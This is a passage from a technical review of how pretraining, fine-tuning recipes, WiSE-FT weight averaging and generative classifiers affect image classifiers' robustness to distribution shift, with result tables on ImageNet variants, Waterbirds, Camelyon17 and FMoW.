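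Nobody has identified the mechanism behind the collapse. The models that collapsed learned the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21k network, so fast overfitting is an unlikely cause. One layer in the sixth block of the transformer changed especially strongly in these models, but freezing it increased the average loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

Using the same fine-tuning recipe for every pretrained model reversed the ranking of the pretraining sets here. It is safer to search over settings for each model, as Steiner and colleagues did with learning rates, and to include the optimizer in the search.

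### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging can recover some of what fine-tuning removes. The best-known method is WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues developed for CLIP. It takes each parameter's value before and after fine-tuning and forms a weighted average:

*W* = *α* · *W*<sub>pre</sub> + (1 − *α*) · *W*<sub>FT</sub>.

The weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can be averaged, with weight *α* on the pretrained model and 1 − *α* on the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so averaging adds no computation at inference. In the original work, averaging improved the robustness of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the best value of *α* has to be found by trial.

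With the SGD recipe, averaging helped all five of these ViT-B/16 networks on Hwang and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the shifted sets, in points.

| Pretraining set | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, *α* = 0.5 | WiSE-FT, best *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | +1.3 | +3.6 | +4.7 (*α* = 0.4) |
| ImageNet-21k | −0.1 | +2.5 | +2.5 (*α* = 0.5) |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | −5.5 | +1.7 | +2.3 (*α* = 0.7) |
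| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −18.1 | −1.6 (*α* = 0.9) |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −21.6 | −2.4 (*α* = 0.9) |

For the networks pretrained on ImageNet, averaging turns a loss or a small gain into a clear gain. For the web-scale networks, an equal average recovers only about half the loss. The results in the last column are too optimistic because the researchers chose *α* using the shifted test sets themselves. At *α* = 0.9, the averaged network is also mostly the pretrained one, so it may have learned little of the new task.

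These results are a harsh test of WiSE-FT, since they come from averaging a good network with one that the SGD recipe had badly damaged. It would make more sense to choose a suitable optimizer before averaging. With another option, training only a new last layer, the two web-scale networks lost just 2.0 points each, although this tends to give lower accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

A study that uses averaging should report accuracy at several values of *α* for every model. If it fixes *α* at 0.5, a model that fine-tuning damages heavily will score lower than it would at a better *α*, and readers may mistake the difference for an effect of pretraining dataset size.

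### New kinds of images and biased fine-tuning data

Whether the benefit of pretraining survives fine-tuning also depends on why a model fails on the shifted images. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* distinguishes two causes. A model may have to *extrapolate* to images unlike any in the fine-tuning set, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones, or the fine-tuning set may be *biased*, for example because most of its cats are indoors and most of its dogs outdoors. The paper argues that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with bias.

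The argument starts with a linear classifier that has weights *w* and learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Each image *x* contributes a multiple of *x* to the gradient, so an update can change the weights only in directions in which the fine-tuning images vary. Let *V* be the space of those directions. Within *V*, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. Outside *V*, the weights never change. The final weights are therefore

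*w*<sub>final</sub> = *w*\* + *P*(*w*<sub>start</sub>),

where *w*\* depends only on the fine-tuning images and *P* keeps the part of the starting weights that lies outside *V*.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier uses three features: the animal's shape, the background and a measure of darkness that is zero in every daytime photograph. Fine-tuning on daytime photographs gives shape and background the same weights whether or not the model was pretrained, so if the background predicts the animal in those photographs, the model will use it either way. Fine-tuning doesn't change the weight on darkness, because that feature is always zero, so pretraining can help on night photographs by giving that weight a good starting value.

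The proof requires a linear model, a loss with a minimum and training to convergence. Deep networks can reach many different solutions, and fine-tuning often stops early, so pretraining could still influence how much they rely on a biased feature. The researchers therefore tested the idea on modified versions of ImageNet, using two pretrained ViT-B/32 networks and three ways of fine-tuning all the parameters.

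| Difference between the fine-tuning and test images | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint goes with the class only in fine-tuning | bias | close to zero |
| The classes have different frequencies | bias | close to zero |
| A random tint appears only in the test | extrapolation | substantial |
| The test images are upside down | extrapolation | substantial |

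Changing the strength of the bias didn't alter the result.

They then trained a classifier to tell shifted images from ImageNet images, and used it to split natural test sets into images that looked unlike ImageNet and images that could have come from it. Across 55 pretrained models, effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R was substantially higher on the images that looked unlike ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2 it was very small for both groups, perhaps because something other than unfamiliar images makes that test set difficult.

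This distinction fits what Andreassen and colleagues saw at the end of fine-tuning. Effective robustness vanished on ImageNet-V2, which resembles ImageNet, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which look quite different. The theorem doesn't directly cover their experiment, though, because pretraining had set the encoder's fixed features, not the last layer's starting weights.

FMoW-WILDS poses two problems, since its test images come from later years than its training images and some regions are under-represented. Experiments on two other tasks suggest how to deal with each. On FMoW-WILDS, starting from a CLIP ResNet-50 gave some effective robustness, and so did retraining the last layer on data with equal numbers of images from each group. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, and combining them worked best. Miller and colleagues had found no such benefit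 on FMoW-WILDS from pretraining on ImageNet, so the choice of pretraining set may matter.

The other task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on the whole set had little effective robustness when scored on its worst group. The same model had both high accuracy and high effective robustness when fine-tuned on just 64 images, which paired photographs of women with edited copies showing the other hair colour. A network trained from scratch on this kind of data needed far more images to reach similar accuracy.

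The paper concludes that neither more pretraining data nor a larger model can overcome bias in the fine-tuning data. Its experiments don't fully establish this, because the tests with artificial bias used networks of only one size and didn't vary the amount of pretraining data from a single source. Even so, the results make it unwise to expect scale alone to solve the problem when a few balanced images might. CounterAnimal's results neither confirm nor contradict the conclusion, because it tests zero-shot models, whose reliance on backgrounds comes from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

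### Larger networks trained only on the target task

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested whether extra parameters make a network rely less on a bias in the target data, a possible remedy if pretraining can't remove the bias. The paper trained ordinary classifiers from scratch, ranging in size from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, and tried different learning rates and weight decay settings at each size. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, the larger networks did no better. The paper reports the same conclusion for its image tasks generally, which also include FMoW-WILDS and Camelyon17-WILDS.

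In Li and colleagues' explanation, the network first learns the spurious feature, the background, which is enough to classify most training images confidently. Those images then produce almost no gradient, so training does little to make the network learn features of the bird itself. The network can memorise the few images in which the background is misleading, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. They cite earlier work in which a larger network even did worse under such shifts.

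The range of sizes is narrow, however. A ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, little more than twice the roughly 26 million in a ResNet-50. The supervised grids compared networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 17, and there too extra parameters added little when data was scarce. No network in this sweep was pretrained, so the sweep can't show whether a larger pretrained network would do better after fine-tuning.

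Li and colleagues ran the sweep as a control, to test whether model size explained the success of their *generative classifiers*, which learn what the images of each class look like and assign a new image to the class that best accounts for it. Their image version has 395 million parameters. The table compares it with ordinary classifiers, also trained from scratch. The shifted score is accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds, on a new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst region in later years for FMoW.

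| Task | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, ID | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

A ResNet-152 is far smaller than the generative model, so the sweep doesn't fully rule out an effect of size. A comparison on text is more convincing, because the generative classifier was smaller than the ordinary one (42 million parameters versus 67 million) and did better on the worst group. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models fall on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy as the ordinary classifiers, so their gains on those two tasks are not gains in effective robustness. The main practical drawback of generative classifiers is that classifying an image takes many passes through the network for every possible class.

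The Camelyon17 result is the most relevant to medical images, but Li and colleagues describe their results on this task as noisy, and Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread. With this much variation, a modest benefit of model size would be hard to detect without many training runs per size.

Pretraining may also help less when the target images are this different from ordinary photographs. In the linear theory, pretraining helps with a new hospital only if it has set useful weights for the ways that hospital's samples differ, such as in staining. Photographs of animals and furniture may provide little information about these differences, however many there are. Checking this would require pretraining several network sizes on nested subsets of both photographs and tissue images, fine-tuning them all on the same hospitals, and testing them on several new ones.
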